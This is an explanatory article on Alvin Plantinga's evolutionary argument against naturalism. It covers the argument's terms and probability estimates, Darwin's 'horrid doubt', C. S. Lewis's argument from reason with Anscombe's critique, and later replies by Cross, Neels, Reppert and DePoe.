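# The evolutionary argument against naturalism and the reliability of evolved cognition

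## The argument and the terms it uses

The evolutionary argument against naturalism is an argument in epistemology and the philosophy of religion that the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga first published in the early 1990s. It concludes that a person who understands it cannot rationally believe both that human minds evolved and that there is no God or anything like God. The argument starts from the fact that natural selection acts on what organisms do. An animal that feeds, flees and mates at the right moments tends to leave descendants, and its beliefs matter to selection only so far as they affect its behavior. Plantinga infers that if nothing guided evolution, there is little reason to expect evolved minds to hold mostly true beliefs. Anyone who accepts this about her own mind then has reason to distrust all her beliefs, including her belief in unguided evolution. Plantinga calls the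 worry about evolved minds "Darwin's Doubt", after a letter in which Darwin raised a similar one.

Dozens of philosophers have replied to the argument. In *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, Troy Cross attributes the debate's persistence to unsettled underlying questions, including what gives a belief its content and how evidence about a belief's origin should affect confidence in it.

### Naturalism and evolution

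In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, his 2010 statement of the argument, Plantinga takes naturalism (N) to be the view that there is no such person as God or anything like God. This is stronger than atheism, because an atheist who believed in Hegel's Absolute or Plato's Idea of the Good would not count as a naturalist. His clear examples of naturalists are Bertrand Russell, Daniel Dennett and Richard Dawkins. He admits that "like God" is vague, and his wording has changed over the years. In *Content and Natural Selection* (2011), he also counts as naturalism the view that God exists but plays no causal role in the world.

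To this he adds materialism about human beings, the view that a person is a wholly physical thing with no immaterial soul. Plantinga justifies the addition by saying that nearly all naturalists are materialists. The addition matters because much of his case for doubting that evolved minds are reliable depends on beliefs being states of the brain. A reply published by Internet Infidels accepts his definition of naturalism but objects that a growing number of naturalists reject materialism, at least if materialism means that a "third-person" description could capture everything about a human being. Cross points out that, on Plantinga's usage, people who think the mind is not physical may not count as naturalists, however firmly they deny that God exists. Plantinga would have to argue separately against anyone who accepts the first half of N but rejects materialism.

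Evolution (E) is the claim that human cognitive faculties arose by the mechanisms that current evolutionary theory describes. The main ones are natural selection and genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene is), working on variation that comes chiefly from random mutation. Plantinga argues against holding N and E together, not against E itself. He sees no comparable difficulty in believing in both evolution and God, since God could have directed the process toward creatures capable of knowledge. He holds that random mutation is compatible with such direction, because a mutation is random in the biologist's sense if it does not arise from the organism's own design plan, which leaves open whether anything else caused or arranged it. Cross says it is unclear whether Plantinga accepts evolutionary theory if the theory includes a stronger kind of randomness.

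### Belief, desire and content

A woman looks out of her window, sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella to the bus stop. She believes it is going to rain, and she wants to stay dry. Neither the belief nor the desire explains the action alone. If she expected rain but enjoyed getting wet, she would leave the umbrella at home, and she would do the same if she wanted to stay dry but expected sunshine. A belief and a desire that together produce an action, as hers do, are called a belief-desire pair.

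The content of her belief is what she believes about the world, in this case that it is going to rain. A belief is true or false because of its content, so hers is true if it rains and false if it does not. Her desire is neither true nor false, though it may be satisfied or frustrated. She can also act sensibly on a false belief. If the clouds pass without rain, she has carried an umbrella she did not need, but if someone empties a bucket of water from a balcony, the umbrella keeps her dry even though her belief about the rain was wrong.

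If materialism is true, her belief is a lasting structure in her nervous system, perhaps a group of connected neurons. Plantinga points out that such a structure has two very different sorts of property. It has neurophysiological properties, such as the number of neurons, how they connect with one another and with muscles, and how fast they fire. It also has content, meaning what she believes. We can see in outline how the neurophysiological properties lead to an arm reaching for the umbrella stand. It is much harder to say whether the content contributes anything. Semantic epiphenomenalism is the view that it does not, and that beliefs cause behavior only through their physical properties.

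### Reliability and the stuck thermometer

A cognitive faculty is a power by which people form beliefs, such as memory, perception or reason. Reliability (R) is the claim that the great bulk of the beliefs our cognitive faculties produce are true. Plantinga never gives an exact proportion. Gerrit Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, finds two figures in Plantinga's 2011 book: more than two thirds in a passage on memory, and at least three quarters a few pages later. Neels does not think the difference matters much. Requiring faculties never to err would be too strict, and a faculty that is right half the time does no better than chance.

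A mind can hold mostly true beliefs and still not be reliable. Plantinga imagines a thermometer stuck at 72 degrees Fahrenheit in a place, perhaps San Diego, where the temperature is 72 degrees nearly all the time. Its readings are nearly always correct, but only by luck. It is not reliable, because it would show 72 in a blizzard too. Reliability therefore depends partly on what the thermometer, or the mind, would do in different circumstances. Plantinga concedes that he cannot say exactly which circumstances count, and he offers "the great bulk are true" only as a rough definition.

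In much of his writing on the subject, Plantinga compares cognitive faculties to instruments whose readings are beliefs. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2000), which excerpts his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, he remarks that a thermometer reading has something like content, because a pointer resting on 70 amounts to the statement that the air is at 70 degrees.

R concerns only the beliefs a creature actually has. As Neels observes, it measures how well a mind avoids false beliefs, not how many truths it misses. The woman with the umbrella could make her weather beliefs very reliable by forming one only when water was already running down the window, but she would often get caught in rain she had not predicted. R also does not follow from the usefulness of beliefs. Plantinga says explicitly that the fact that beliefs help a creature survive and reproduce does not mean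 they come from reliable faculties.

### Conditional probability and weighted averages

Plantinga states his doubt as a claim about a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose that in the woman's town it rains on 30 mornings out of 100. The bus is on time on 15 of those 30 wet mornings and on 63 of the 70 dry ones. The probability that the bus is on time, given rain, is then 15/30, or 0.5. Given a dry morning it is 63/70, or 0.9. The general rule, for any B whose probability is above zero, is:

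P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The order of the two events in a conditional probability matters. The bus is on time on 78 mornings, and 15 of those are wet, so the probability of rain given a punctual bus is 15/78, or about 0.19, while the probability of a punctual bus given rain is 0.5.

To find the overall probability that the bus is on time, one takes the probability in each case, multiplies it by the probability of that case, and adds the results:

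(0.5 × 0.3) + (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.15 + 0.63 = 0.78

This is a weighted average, so it always falls between the lowest and highest of the separate figures. Here it is closer to 0.9 because most mornings are dry. The rule works only if the cases do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

Plantinga uses it to estimate P(R | N and E), the probability that our faculties are reliable, given naturalism and evolution. His cases are the different ways in which belief might be related to behavior; he lists five in his 1993 book and four in the statement of 2010. Writing H₁, H₂ and so on for the cases, the formula is:

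P(R | N and E) = P(R | N and E and H₁) × P(H₁ | N and E) + P(R | N and E and H₂) × P(H₂ | N and E) + …

The weights are also conditional. Each weight is how likely a particular relation between belief and behavior would be if naturalism and evolution were true, which may differ from how likely one thinks that relation is outright.

Sometimes we don't know all the numbers. If a newcomer to the town knows how often it rains and how reliable the bus is on wet mornings, but nothing about dry mornings, she can say only that the overall figure is between 0.15 and 0.85. If she also doesn't know how often it rains, she cannot narrow it down at all. Plantinga calls such a probability inscrutable, meaning that we cannot reasonably assign it any value, even a rough one. This is different from assigning it 0.5, which would be a definite estimate.

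The probability in the argument could be objective or epistemic. An objective probability is a fact about the world that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as the tendency of a fair coin to land heads half the time. An epistemic probability is how strongly a rational person should believe something. Neels reports that in 1993 Plantinga preferred the objective kind but thought either would serve, and that by 2011 he was saying he meant only objective probability.

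### The three steps

The argument also needs the idea of a defeater, a new belief that makes it irrational to go on holding another belief as before. In Neels's example, a man is sure that if he had run around campus without his pants last night, he would remember it. A friend then tells him how much he drank. If he believes the friend, he can no longer rationally be sure that he would remember. He has not learned that he did it, but a defeater can take away a person's grounds for confidence without showing that anything is false.

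With that in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. P(R | N and E) is low or inscrutable.
2. A person who believes N and E, and who sees that the first step is true, therefore has a defeater for R.
3. A defeater for R is a defeater for every belief her faculties produce, and so for N and E as well.

The first step relies on the idea that selection rewards useful behavior, and that useful behavior can accompany false beliefs. The second applies a general doubt about evolved minds to the believer's own mind, which Merricks (2002) makes explicit in *Conditional Probability and Defeat* by writing of R as "specified to oneself". As Neels puts it, Plantinga treats faculties as innocent until proven guilty, and he argues that N and E supply the proof. He therefore differs from the sceptic who asks everyone to justify their faculties before trusting them.

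The third step holds because every belief a person has comes from one of her faculties. She cannot restore her confidence by testing those faculties, because she would have to use them to run the test and read the result. Plantinga concludes that the conjunction of N and E is self-defeating. He extends this conclusion to naturalism alone because, he argues, a naturalist has no serious alternative to evolution for explaining how living things came about.

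In his 2011 book, Plantinga sets out the argument in five numbered lines. In the first, he claims only that the probability is low, omitting "or inscrutable". Neels points out a small gap in this version. Plantinga concludes without qualification that nobody can rationally accept N and E, but the earlier lines give a defeater only to someone who accepts N and E and has noticed that the probability is low. In 2010, Plantinga had limited the conclusion to people who know the argument and see how N and E bear on R.

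### Irrational to believe, which is not the same as false

Plantinga claims that no informed person could rationally believe N and E, even though it might be true and might even have overwhelming evidence behind it. Cross warns that, despite its name, the argument is not a case for thinking naturalism untrue. He compares its conclusion with a sentence made famous by the philosopher G. E. Moore: "I don't believe it's raining but as a matter of fact it is." The sentence would be true of the woman at the window if it were raining while she dozed and had no view about the weather, but she could not sensibly believe it about herself.

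The comparison applies to the result but not to the reason for it. Cross adds that Moore's sentence causes trouble because it is about the speaker's own beliefs, whereas N and E is about God and the history of life. Plantinga needs all three steps because he has to reach his result through R.

More evidence for evolution does not answer the argument, because Plantinga grants that evidence and asks whether a naturalist is entitled to rely on it. He says that reason requires the naturalist to withhold R, meaning that she should neither believe nor deny that her faculties are reliable.

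### Versions of the argument

Plantinga first published the argument in 1991, in the journal *Logos*, and it became widely known through chapter 12 of his 1993 book *Warrant and Proper Function*. That chapter contains two arguments, which Fitelson and Sober treat separately in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism* (1998). The "preliminary argument" tried to show that N and E is probably false, by arguing that P(N and E | R) is low. The "main argument" is the one with the three steps. Plantinga developed the main argument further in an unpublished 1994 manuscript, *Naturalism Defeated*, where, according to Fitelson and Sober, he denied having meant that a low probability is enough by itself to produce a defeater. He later acknowledged an error in the preliminary argument, credited Fitelson and Sober with helping him see it, and offered a repair in *Warranted Christian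 Belief* (2000). Cross notes that Plantinga has since dropped the preliminary argument from his presentations, and suspects that it may be the source of the misleading name.

In 2002 James Beilby edited *Naturalism Defeated?*, a collection of eleven critical essays with Plantinga's replies. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews singles out the causal role of content as what Plantinga keeps pressing naturalists to explain. In *Knowledge of God* (2008), Plantinga dropped the list of possible relations between belief and behavior and based the first step on semantic epiphenomenalism alone. He published the five-line version of the argument in *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011). Cross finds these changes hard to track because Plantinga tends to present a new version without saying whether he has given up the old one.

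## Earlier doubts about evolved minds and the argument from reason

Darwin suspected that explaining where minds come from might weaken our trust in them, though his worry was narrower than Plantinga's. In the 1940s the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis developed a related idea into what philosophers now call the argument from reason. Readers often conflate Lewis's argument with Plantinga's, but a good answer to one may not answer the other.

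### Darwin's letter to William Graham

The name "Darwin's Doubt" comes from a sentence in a letter Darwin wrote to William Graham, a philosopher and political economist (Darwin Correspondence Project, *To William Graham 3 July 1881*). Darwin was thanking Graham for his new book, *The Creed of Science*. Graham had claimed that wherever scientists find a law of nature, they also find purpose. Darwin replied that he could not see this, because gravitation holds on the moon and he did not think it followed that there was any purpose there. But he granted that Graham had expressed an "inward conviction" that Darwin himself held, that the universe is not the result of chance. He added that with him "the horrid doubt always arises" whether the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals are trustworthy, and he asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey.

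Darwin was therefore doubting a conviction that favors religion, whereas Plantinga directs the doubt at naturalism. In 1993 Plantinga nevertheless took Darwin to be worried about human cognitive faculties in general. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, argues instead that Darwin distrusted only abstruse metaphysical and theological beliefs and beliefs that rest on intuition instead of evidence. In 1860 Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that a man thinking about God was like a dog speculating on the mind of Newton. In his autobiography he asked whether an evolved mind could be trusted with "such grand conclusions" as the existence of a First Cause. A few weeks after writing to Graham, he told the civil servant Thomas Farrer that he could put little faith in the "so-called intuitions of the human mind", because he could not doubt that it had developed from a mind like an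 animal's. The letter to Farrer is Wollen's best evidence, because Darwin could hardly have called evolution beyond doubt in the same sentence if he had thought that evolution cast doubt on every belief.

Wollen is persuasive about what Darwin meant, and Plantinga has since accepted that Darwin was probably thinking of religious and philosophical convictions. Plantinga therefore loses Darwin's support but none of his premises, and Wollen himself finds the evolutionary argument quite persuasive. It is less clear that Darwin was justified in limiting his doubt to such convictions. Graham raised this difficulty with him within weeks, in *From William Graham* (1881). He wrote that nobody thinks evolution makes human reasoning suspect, even though reasoning developed in the same way as intuition and animals share it, and he asked why intuition should be any different. Graham wanted to clear intuition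 of suspicion by treating it like reasoning, whereas Plantinga treats the two alike and suspects both.

In his letter, Graham admitted that people cannot check their intuitions against one another as they check what they see and hear. A defender of Darwin could use this difference to argue that the doubt applies only to metaphysics. Plantinga would reply that checking one observation against another still relies on evolved faculties.

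### Balfour and Haldane

Other writers turned similar doubts against materialism before Lewis did. In *Orthodoxy* (1908), G. K. Chesterton imagined a sceptic asking why good logic should not mislead us as much as bad logic, if both are movements in the brain of a bewildered ape. The statesman and philosopher Arthur Balfour made a similar argument in *Theism and Humanism*, his Gifford Lectures of 1914. According to Lewisiana.nl's *Notes to 'What Lewis really did to Miracles'*, Balfour's argument was very similar to Lewis's, and G. E. Moore's criticism of it apparently resembled the criticism Lewis later faced. Balfour also used "irrational" and "non-rational" interchangeably, the habit for which Lewis was criticised.

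The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a very short version of the argument in *Possible Worlds* (1927). He wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he had no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true, and therefore no reason to suppose that his brain was made of atoms.

The first of these steps needs support. The motions of a pocket calculator's parts wholly determine what it displays, yet we have good reason to trust the display because the manufacturer designed the calculator to give correct answers. So physical determination alone does not remove our reason for trust. A defender of Haldane could reply that no one designed the human brain to give true answers, which would bring the argument close to Plantinga's. Or she could reply that the calculator does not really reason, and that a brain made only of atoms would not either. Lewis took the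 second approach.

### Lewis's argument in *Miracles*

Lewis published his argument in 1947 in "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist", the third chapter of *Miracles* (first edition, transcribed by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). He defined naturalism as the doctrine that only nature exists, and that nature is a single interlocking system, so that every event could in principle be explained as its necessary product. His definition concerns how events come about, whereas Plantinga's concerns God. Lewis allowed that a naturalist could believe in a god of sorts, provided that the god was part of the system.

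His argument has five steps.

1. Everything we know beyond our immediate sensations, we infer from them. So unless human reasoning is valid, no science can be true.
2. No thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it.
3. What holds of each particular thought also holds of human reasoning as a whole.
4. If naturalism is true, irrational causes can fully explain every thought, because each thought is wholly a product of nature, and nature is not rational.
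5. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including the reasoning that leads people to naturalism.

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises. Lewis used the word more loosely, for thinking that gives real insight into how things are.

The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Lewis supported with everyday cases. One man thinks a dog is dangerous because he has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. Another thinks so because the dog is black and a black dog bit him when he was a child. Both explanations account for the belief, but the second discredits it. Similarly, we do not search the house for snakes if we know the person reporting them has delirium tremens. Lewis thought that a naturalist who applied this rule to other people's beliefs had to apply it to his own. If the naturalist gave up the rule,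 he would have to admit that thoughts produced by lunacy or alcohol were as good as his.

Lewis also considered the answer that some creatures might have happened to think more truly than others, survived more often because of it, and passed on their habits of thought. He replied that we know about heredity and the struggle for existence only by inference, so a naturalist who uses them to prove that inference is valid has assumed what he set out to prove. Lewis added that even if we grant those facts, the naturalist still has to argue that a thought must be at least partly true because it is useful, which is another inference.

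Lewis's second reply came close to Plantinga's argument because it distinguished useful thoughts from true ones. But he did not ask how likely useful thoughts were to be true. He objected only that the naturalist had no right to use reasoning to get from one to the other. This objection works against someone who claims to prove the validity of reason from scratch, but less well against a naturalist who takes reason for granted and offers evolution as an account of how it arose. Lewis himself said that everyone must begin by accepting reason, since any argument for or against it must assume that its own reasoning is valid.

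### Anscombe's objection

On 2 February 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic, read the Socratic Club in Oxford a paper criticizing the chapter. She agreed with Lewis that naturalism in his sense was untenable, as Smilde (2011) points out in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, but she thought he had chosen a bad argument against it.

Anscombe's main complaint was that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Irrational causes, such as prejudice or delirium, tend to produce unreasonable beliefs, while non-rational causes, such as neurons firing, cannot themselves be reasonable or unreasonable. Lewis's examples all involve irrational causes, but naturalism implies only that our thoughts have non-rational ones. Suppose a neurologist traced every event in a woman's brain, from the light reaching her eyes to her belief that it was going to rain. This would give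 us no new reason to distrust her belief, but learning that she expected rain every morning, whatever the sky looked like, would.

The distinction between irrational and non-rational causes defeats Lewis's second step. His examples support a rule about irrational causes, but naturalism does not imply that all thoughts have such causes. Naturalism may well imply that non-rational causes explain every thought, but his examples do not support a rule about those.

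Anscombe also asked what Lewis could mean by doubting whether reasoning was valid. We can explain how a valid argument differs from an invalid one, and she saw nothing in naturalism to prevent us from giving that explanation or meaning it. Finally, she said that what counts as a full explanation depends on what someone wants to know. "Because he wants a cup of tea" may fully explain why Peter is boiling water, though a chemist would want a different explanation. So a complete account of a thought as brain events need not rule out an account that gives the thinker's reasons. If a man has good reasons, she wrote, and "they are genuinely his reasons", then his thought is rational, whatever causal statements we make about him.

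The American philosopher Victor Reppert, who has done most to revive Lewis's argument, responded to that last remark in *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* (2007). He says that calling reasons genuinely someone's own already makes a claim about what produces and sustains the belief. He has a point. A politician may recite excellent arguments for a policy that he supports only because a donor likes it, and we would not say that he holds his view for those reasons. But this does not rescue Lewis's 1947 argument. It replaces the worry about irrational causes with the question of whether reasons can affect what a physical brain does, and the causal role of content becomes just as pressing in Plantinga's argument.

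### The revision of 1960

Lewis conceded in 1948 that "valid" was a bad word for what he meant. More than a decade later, he rewrote the chapter for a paperback edition. By Smilde's count, he kept the first six paragraphs and replaced the remaining ten with twenty-five new ones. In that chapter and the next, he stopped calling natural causes "irrational". He also retitled the chapter "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism", removing the title's claim that the naturalist contradicts himself.

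The new argument depends on a distinction between two uses of the word "because". When we say that Grandpa is ill because he ate lobster yesterday, we give the cause of his illness. When we say that he must be ill because he hasn't got up yet, we give a ground for believing that he is ill, not the cause of his illness. In *The Self-Defeat of Naturalism*, DePoe reconstructs the rest of the argument as follows. Rational thought requires people to hold some beliefs because they see that those beliefs follow from others. Naturalism allows only causes and effects. It therefore excludes rational thought, and nobody can rationally accept a position that does so.

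A naturalist will reply that one belief can be both the cause of another and a ground for it. DePoe answers, following Lewis, that any belief has countless logical consequences, while a given brain state has only one effect. We can think "this is glass" without drawing every conclusion that follows, and often we draw none. DePoe also argues that if physical causes are sufficient, the content of a belief has no causal role.

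The first answer is weaker than it looks, because a calculator's physical causes also select one consequence out of many. When someone multiplies 7 by 8, the calculator displays 56 without adding that the result is even or greater than 50, and 56 does follow. Lewis's defenders can reply that the calculator does not see that it follows. John Searle, for instance, holds that a machine computes only relative to an observer who interprets it, whereas a human mind needs no such interpreter. DePoe appeals to experience, since students who hear that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man can see for themselves what follows. The two sides disagree about whether that act of seeing could be a physical process, and the distinction between the two senses of "because" does not settle that question.

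In 1981 Anscombe wrote that the revised chapter was a real improvement, but she still saw much to criticize. She complained that Lewis never explored his own idea that an act of knowing must be determined by what is known. She also thought no one had yet answered his question of how the grounds for a belief are connected with its actually occurring. Smilde reports that Lewis and Anscombe each later claimed to have won the debate.

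Commentators also disagree somewhat about what sort of argument the revision contains. Smilde borrows a distinction from Reppert and says that Lewis moved from a sceptical threat to a best explanation. On this reading, Lewis stopped warning that reason might not work and began treating reason as a fact that naturalism cannot explain. Van Inwagen (2011), in *C. S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism*, takes Lewis to conclude that if naturalism is true, none of our beliefs is based on reasoning. That would still make belief in naturalism irrational, so the threat of self-defeat remains even if Lewis gave it less emphasis.

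### Reppert and Nagel

Reppert's book *C. S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea* (2003) restates the argument to take account of Anscombe's criticism. No one rationally infers a belief if non-rational causes can fully explain it. If naturalism is true, non-rational causes can fully explain every belief, so no one rationally infers anything, and no one has good reason to accept naturalism. Anscombe could still object to the word "fully", since an explanation may be complete for the purposes of physics and leave room for another in terms of reasons. Reppert denies that this is enough, and concludes that we need explanations by reasons that do not reduce to physical ones.

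He thinks theism would make such explanations possible, but that an immaterial soul might too, as might idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. Lewis went further in *Miracles*, arguing that human reason cannot come from anything non-rational, and that a chain of minds each depending on another must end in a Reason that exists on its own. This further argument needs additional premises, which someone can reject while accepting the argument from reason.

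Some philosophers would also reject Lewis's description of nature. If consciousness is a non-physical property that emerges in complex brains, nature may contain more than one kind of cause, and a person can agree with much of what Lewis says about reasoning without believing in the supernatural. Thomas Nagel opposes materialism without adopting theism in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), whose subtitle describes the materialist neo-Darwinian conception of nature as "almost certainly false". DePoe cites him as a naturalist who is sceptical of Darwinian evolution, and to whom Plantinga's argument therefore does not apply. Nagel may not be a naturalist in Plantinga's sense, however, because Plantinga assumes that naturalists are materialists.

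### How the two arguments differ

Plantinga has called Lewis's argument an ancestor of his own, and Reppert brings the two closer in his book by also arguing that our faculties would probably be unreliable if naturalistic evolution had produced them. But the argument from reason is about whether anyone could draw an inference at all in a purely physical world, while Plantinga's is about how probable it is that evolved beliefs are mostly true. Plantinga says that his argument neither assumes nor concludes that unguided evolution could not produce reliable faculties. Lewis thought that a purely natural creature could not reason, however it had come about, so his argument does not depend on evolution.

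DePoe thinks Lewis chose the better standard. He imagines a man whose experiences all come from a computer simulation and who believes there are five apple trees in front of him. There are no trees, and nearly everything the man believes about his surroundings is false. Yet if he infers from this belief that the number of trees is odd, he has reasoned well. DePoe concludes that rationality does not require reliable faculties, and that Plantinga was wrong to make it depend on them.

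The example shows that someone can reason well and still have false beliefs, but it does little to weaken Plantinga's argument. DePoe stipulates that the man does not know about the simulation, whereas Plantinga's second step concerns someone who has come to think that her faculties are probably unreliable, or that she cannot tell whether they are. If the man learned where his experiences came from, he could no longer rationally believe in the trees, even if he were still good at arithmetic.

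A naturalist could therefore answer either argument and still face the other. If neuroscientists fully explained how a brain recognizes that a conclusion follows from its premises, that would answer Lewis's objection, but Plantinga could still ask how likely evolution was to have given that brain true premises. If biologists showed that selection strongly favors true beliefs, that would raise the probability of reliable cognition in Plantinga's argument, but a follower of Lewis could reply that a creature might have many true beliefs without having reasoned its way to any of them.

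## Plantinga's estimate of the probability of reliable faculties

Plantinga found a modern statement of Darwin's Doubt in the philosopher Patricia Churchland's work. In *Epistemology in The Age of Neuroscience*, Churchland (1987) argued that findings about the brain should change how philosophers think about knowledge. She argued that the main function of nervous systems is to get an animal's body parts where they should be for it to survive, so that it succeeds at feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing. True belief is not a goal of human nervous systems, and she wrote that "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost." In her view, a more elaborate way of representing the world helps an animal only if it suits the animal's way of life and improves its chances of survival.

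Plantinga takes Patricia Churchland to mean that selection acts directly only on behavior, and he suggests she can be read as saying that P(R | N and E) is low. He admits that she never mentions naturalism but thinks she takes it for granted, because truth would not have come last if God had guided evolution toward creatures capable of knowledge.

This goes further than Churchland's remark, which is about what nervous systems are for, not how often beliefs are true. A nervous system could have another purpose and still produce mostly true beliefs, just as a postal worker who delivers letters successfully probably knows the streets, even though the job is only to deliver letters. In a lecture outline, Plantinga contrasts Darwin and Churchland with Karl Popper and W. V. O. Quine, who reasoned in this way. Popper held that since we have evolved and survived, our guesses about the world are probably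 mostly right. Quine thought that creatures whose predictions always went wrong would have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind." Plantinga replies that whether they are right depends entirely on how belief is related to behavior.

### Creatures on another planet

Plantinga asks us to imagine a population of creatures much like us, on a planet much like Earth, who form beliefs, reason and change their minds. They evolved in the way biologists describe, and nobody guided the process. He asks how likely it is that their faculties are reliable. In *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (2007), on the Internet Infidels site, he says he starts with these creatures instead of humans to avoid distractions and "species chauvinism", the temptation to judge our own species favorably.

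Asking about imagined creatures also helps us set aside evidence that is not part of N and E. When we ask about ourselves, it is hard not to think of working aircraft and successful surgery, which seem to show that human faculties are reliable. All we know about the imagined creatures is roughly what they are like and how they came about, so we have to judge their reliability on that basis. Plantinga then argues that we should draw the same conclusion about ourselves, because our faculties have the same kind of origin.

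### Four relations between belief and behavior

Plantinga lists four possibilities for these creatures, which he says exclude one another and cover every case.

1. Their beliefs do not cause their behavior. This is epiphenomenalism, and Plantinga traces the idea to the biologist T. H. Huxley, who compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine.
2. Their beliefs cause their behavior, but not through their content. This is semantic epiphenomenalism.
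3. Their beliefs cause their behavior through their content, but are maladaptive, so the creatures would be better off without them.
4. Their beliefs cause their behavior through their content and are adaptive. Plantinga takes this to be the common-sense view of our own beliefs.

If the content of beliefs has no effect on behavior, selection cannot favor true beliefs over false ones. Plantinga imagines a creature who believes he is at an elegant Oxford dinner while he is in a swamp, fighting off crocodiles. As long as the belief doesn't influence how he fights, it does him no harm. Plantinga adds that a large set of propositions picked at random is unlikely to contain far more truths than falsehoods. In a note, he concedes that a creature's beliefs are not quite a random set, since somebody believes each of them. He isn't sure what difference that makes, and suggests that the probability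 of reliability in this case may be inscrutable rather than low.

A species could survive with maladaptive beliefs, because harmful traits can persist. Neels compares such beliefs to sickle-cell anemia, which persists through its genetic connection with something useful. Plantinga thinks reliability would be improbable in this case too, but he considers the case so unlikely that he can leave it out of the calculation.

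Plantinga thinks adaptive beliefs that work through their content are less likely to be mostly true than one might expect, because many different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same useful action, such as running from a tiger. In 1993 he put the probability that our faculties are reliable in this case at somewhat more than a half. By 2007 he had raised it to about 0.9, "to concede as much as possible to the opposition", though he thought it might instead be inscrutable.

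Plantinga's four cases leave out two possibilities. Beliefs might be neither helpful nor harmful overall, and a creature's beliefs about food might affect its behavior through their content while its beliefs about the stars do not. The first omission matters little, because Plantinga goes on to reduce the four cases to two, based only on whether content affects behavior. The second is harder to fix, since a creature with both sorts of belief fits neither case, but the two cases are still usable as a simplification.

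### The figure of 0.41

Plantinga finds it very hard to see how the content of a belief could affect what a physical brain does. He therefore gives a probability of 0.7 to the possibility that content has no effect, given naturalism and evolution, and 0.3 to the possibility that it has one. He puts the probability of reliable faculties at 0.2 if content has no effect and 0.9 if it does. The weighted average is:

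P(R | N and E) = (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

Plantinga says that the idea of exact calculation here is laughable, and that he is offering only vague estimates. He also says that we can change the figures significantly without changing the result much. The table shows how changing one figure at a time affects the result.

| Figure changed | New value | P(R \| N and E) |
|---|---|---|
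| None | – | 0.41 |
| Reliability if content affects behavior (0.9) | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Reliability if content has no effect (0.2) | 0 | 0.27 |
| | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Probability that content affects behavior (0.3) | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| | 0.9 | 0.83 |

Plantinga's generous estimate of 0.9 for reliability when content affects behavior makes little difference to the total. Raising it to 1 would bring the total to only 0.44, because that case has less than a third of the weight. The weight matters much more, since the total rises above a half once the probability that content affects behavior passes 3/7, or about 0.43.

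Plantinga cites the results 0.44 and 0.55 as evidence that the details don't matter. But he describes his conclusion as a probability below 0.5 "at any rate", and 0.55 is above that. He could reply that a naturalist who gave her own faculties a 0.55 chance of being reliable still shouldn't trust them. That may be right, but it would defend the second step of the argument, from a modest probability to a defeater, rather than the claim that the probability is low.

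Neels also argues that most people who hear the argument already believe that what they think affects what they do, and would give this possibility nearly all the weight. Someone who gave it a weight of 0.95 and kept Plantinga's other figures would get a total of about 0.87. Plantinga can answer that the weights must be conditional on naturalism and evolution, and that materialism makes the common-sense view improbable however obvious it seems. Neels doubts this. He sees no reason why naturalism should count against the common-sense view, and points out that physicalists often accuse dualists of leaving the mind with no effect on behavior. The figure of 0.41 therefore depends on Plantinga's case for semantic epiphenomenalism.

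In his lecture outline, Plantinga calls the argument for a low estimate "pretty weak" and suggests that agnosticism may be more sensible. Someone who accepted his figures of 0.9 and 0.2 but had no idea how to weight them could say only that the overall probability lay between the two. The philosopher Paul Draper, in his reply for Internet Infidels, is convinced that the probability is inscrutable, and says that Plantinga's first premise would be false if it were simply that the probability is low.

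### A thousand beliefs

Later in the 2010 essay, Plantinga makes a second estimate, with a far more dramatic result. Some materialists hold that a belief's having a certain content is the same thing as its having certain neurophysiological properties. If they are right, content affects behavior, because those properties do. Plantinga replies that the properties would have the same effects on behavior whether the content was true or false. He says that if we know only that a belief is adaptive, we have to put its probability of being true at about 0.5. He reaches the same figure for the materialist view that content arises from physical properties but isn't identical to them.

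He then supposes that a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs and that reliable faculties would have to make at least three quarters of them true. The reasoning is easiest to follow with only four beliefs. If each is as likely to be true as false, there are 16 equally likely patterns of truth and falsehood. In one pattern all four beliefs are true, and in four patterns exactly one is false, so the chance that at least three are true is 5/16, or about 0.31. With 20 beliefs, the chance that at least 15 are true falls to about 0.02, and with 100 beliefs, the chance of at least 75 is about 3 in 10 million. For 1,000 beliefs, one adds up the chances of getting exactly 750 true, exactly 751, and so on to 1,000:

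P(at least 750 true) = [C(1000, 750) + C(1000, 751) + … + C(1000, 1000)] × 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹

Here C(1000, 750) is the number of ways to choose 750 beliefs from 1,000. The result is just under 10⁻⁵⁸, the upper bound that Plantinga reports and credits to the mathematician Paul Zwier.

If this estimate is right, Plantinga hardly needs the weighted average. He had allowed a 0.9 chance of reliability if content affected behavior, but now he gives reliability almost no chance even on a materialist view in which content does affect behavior.

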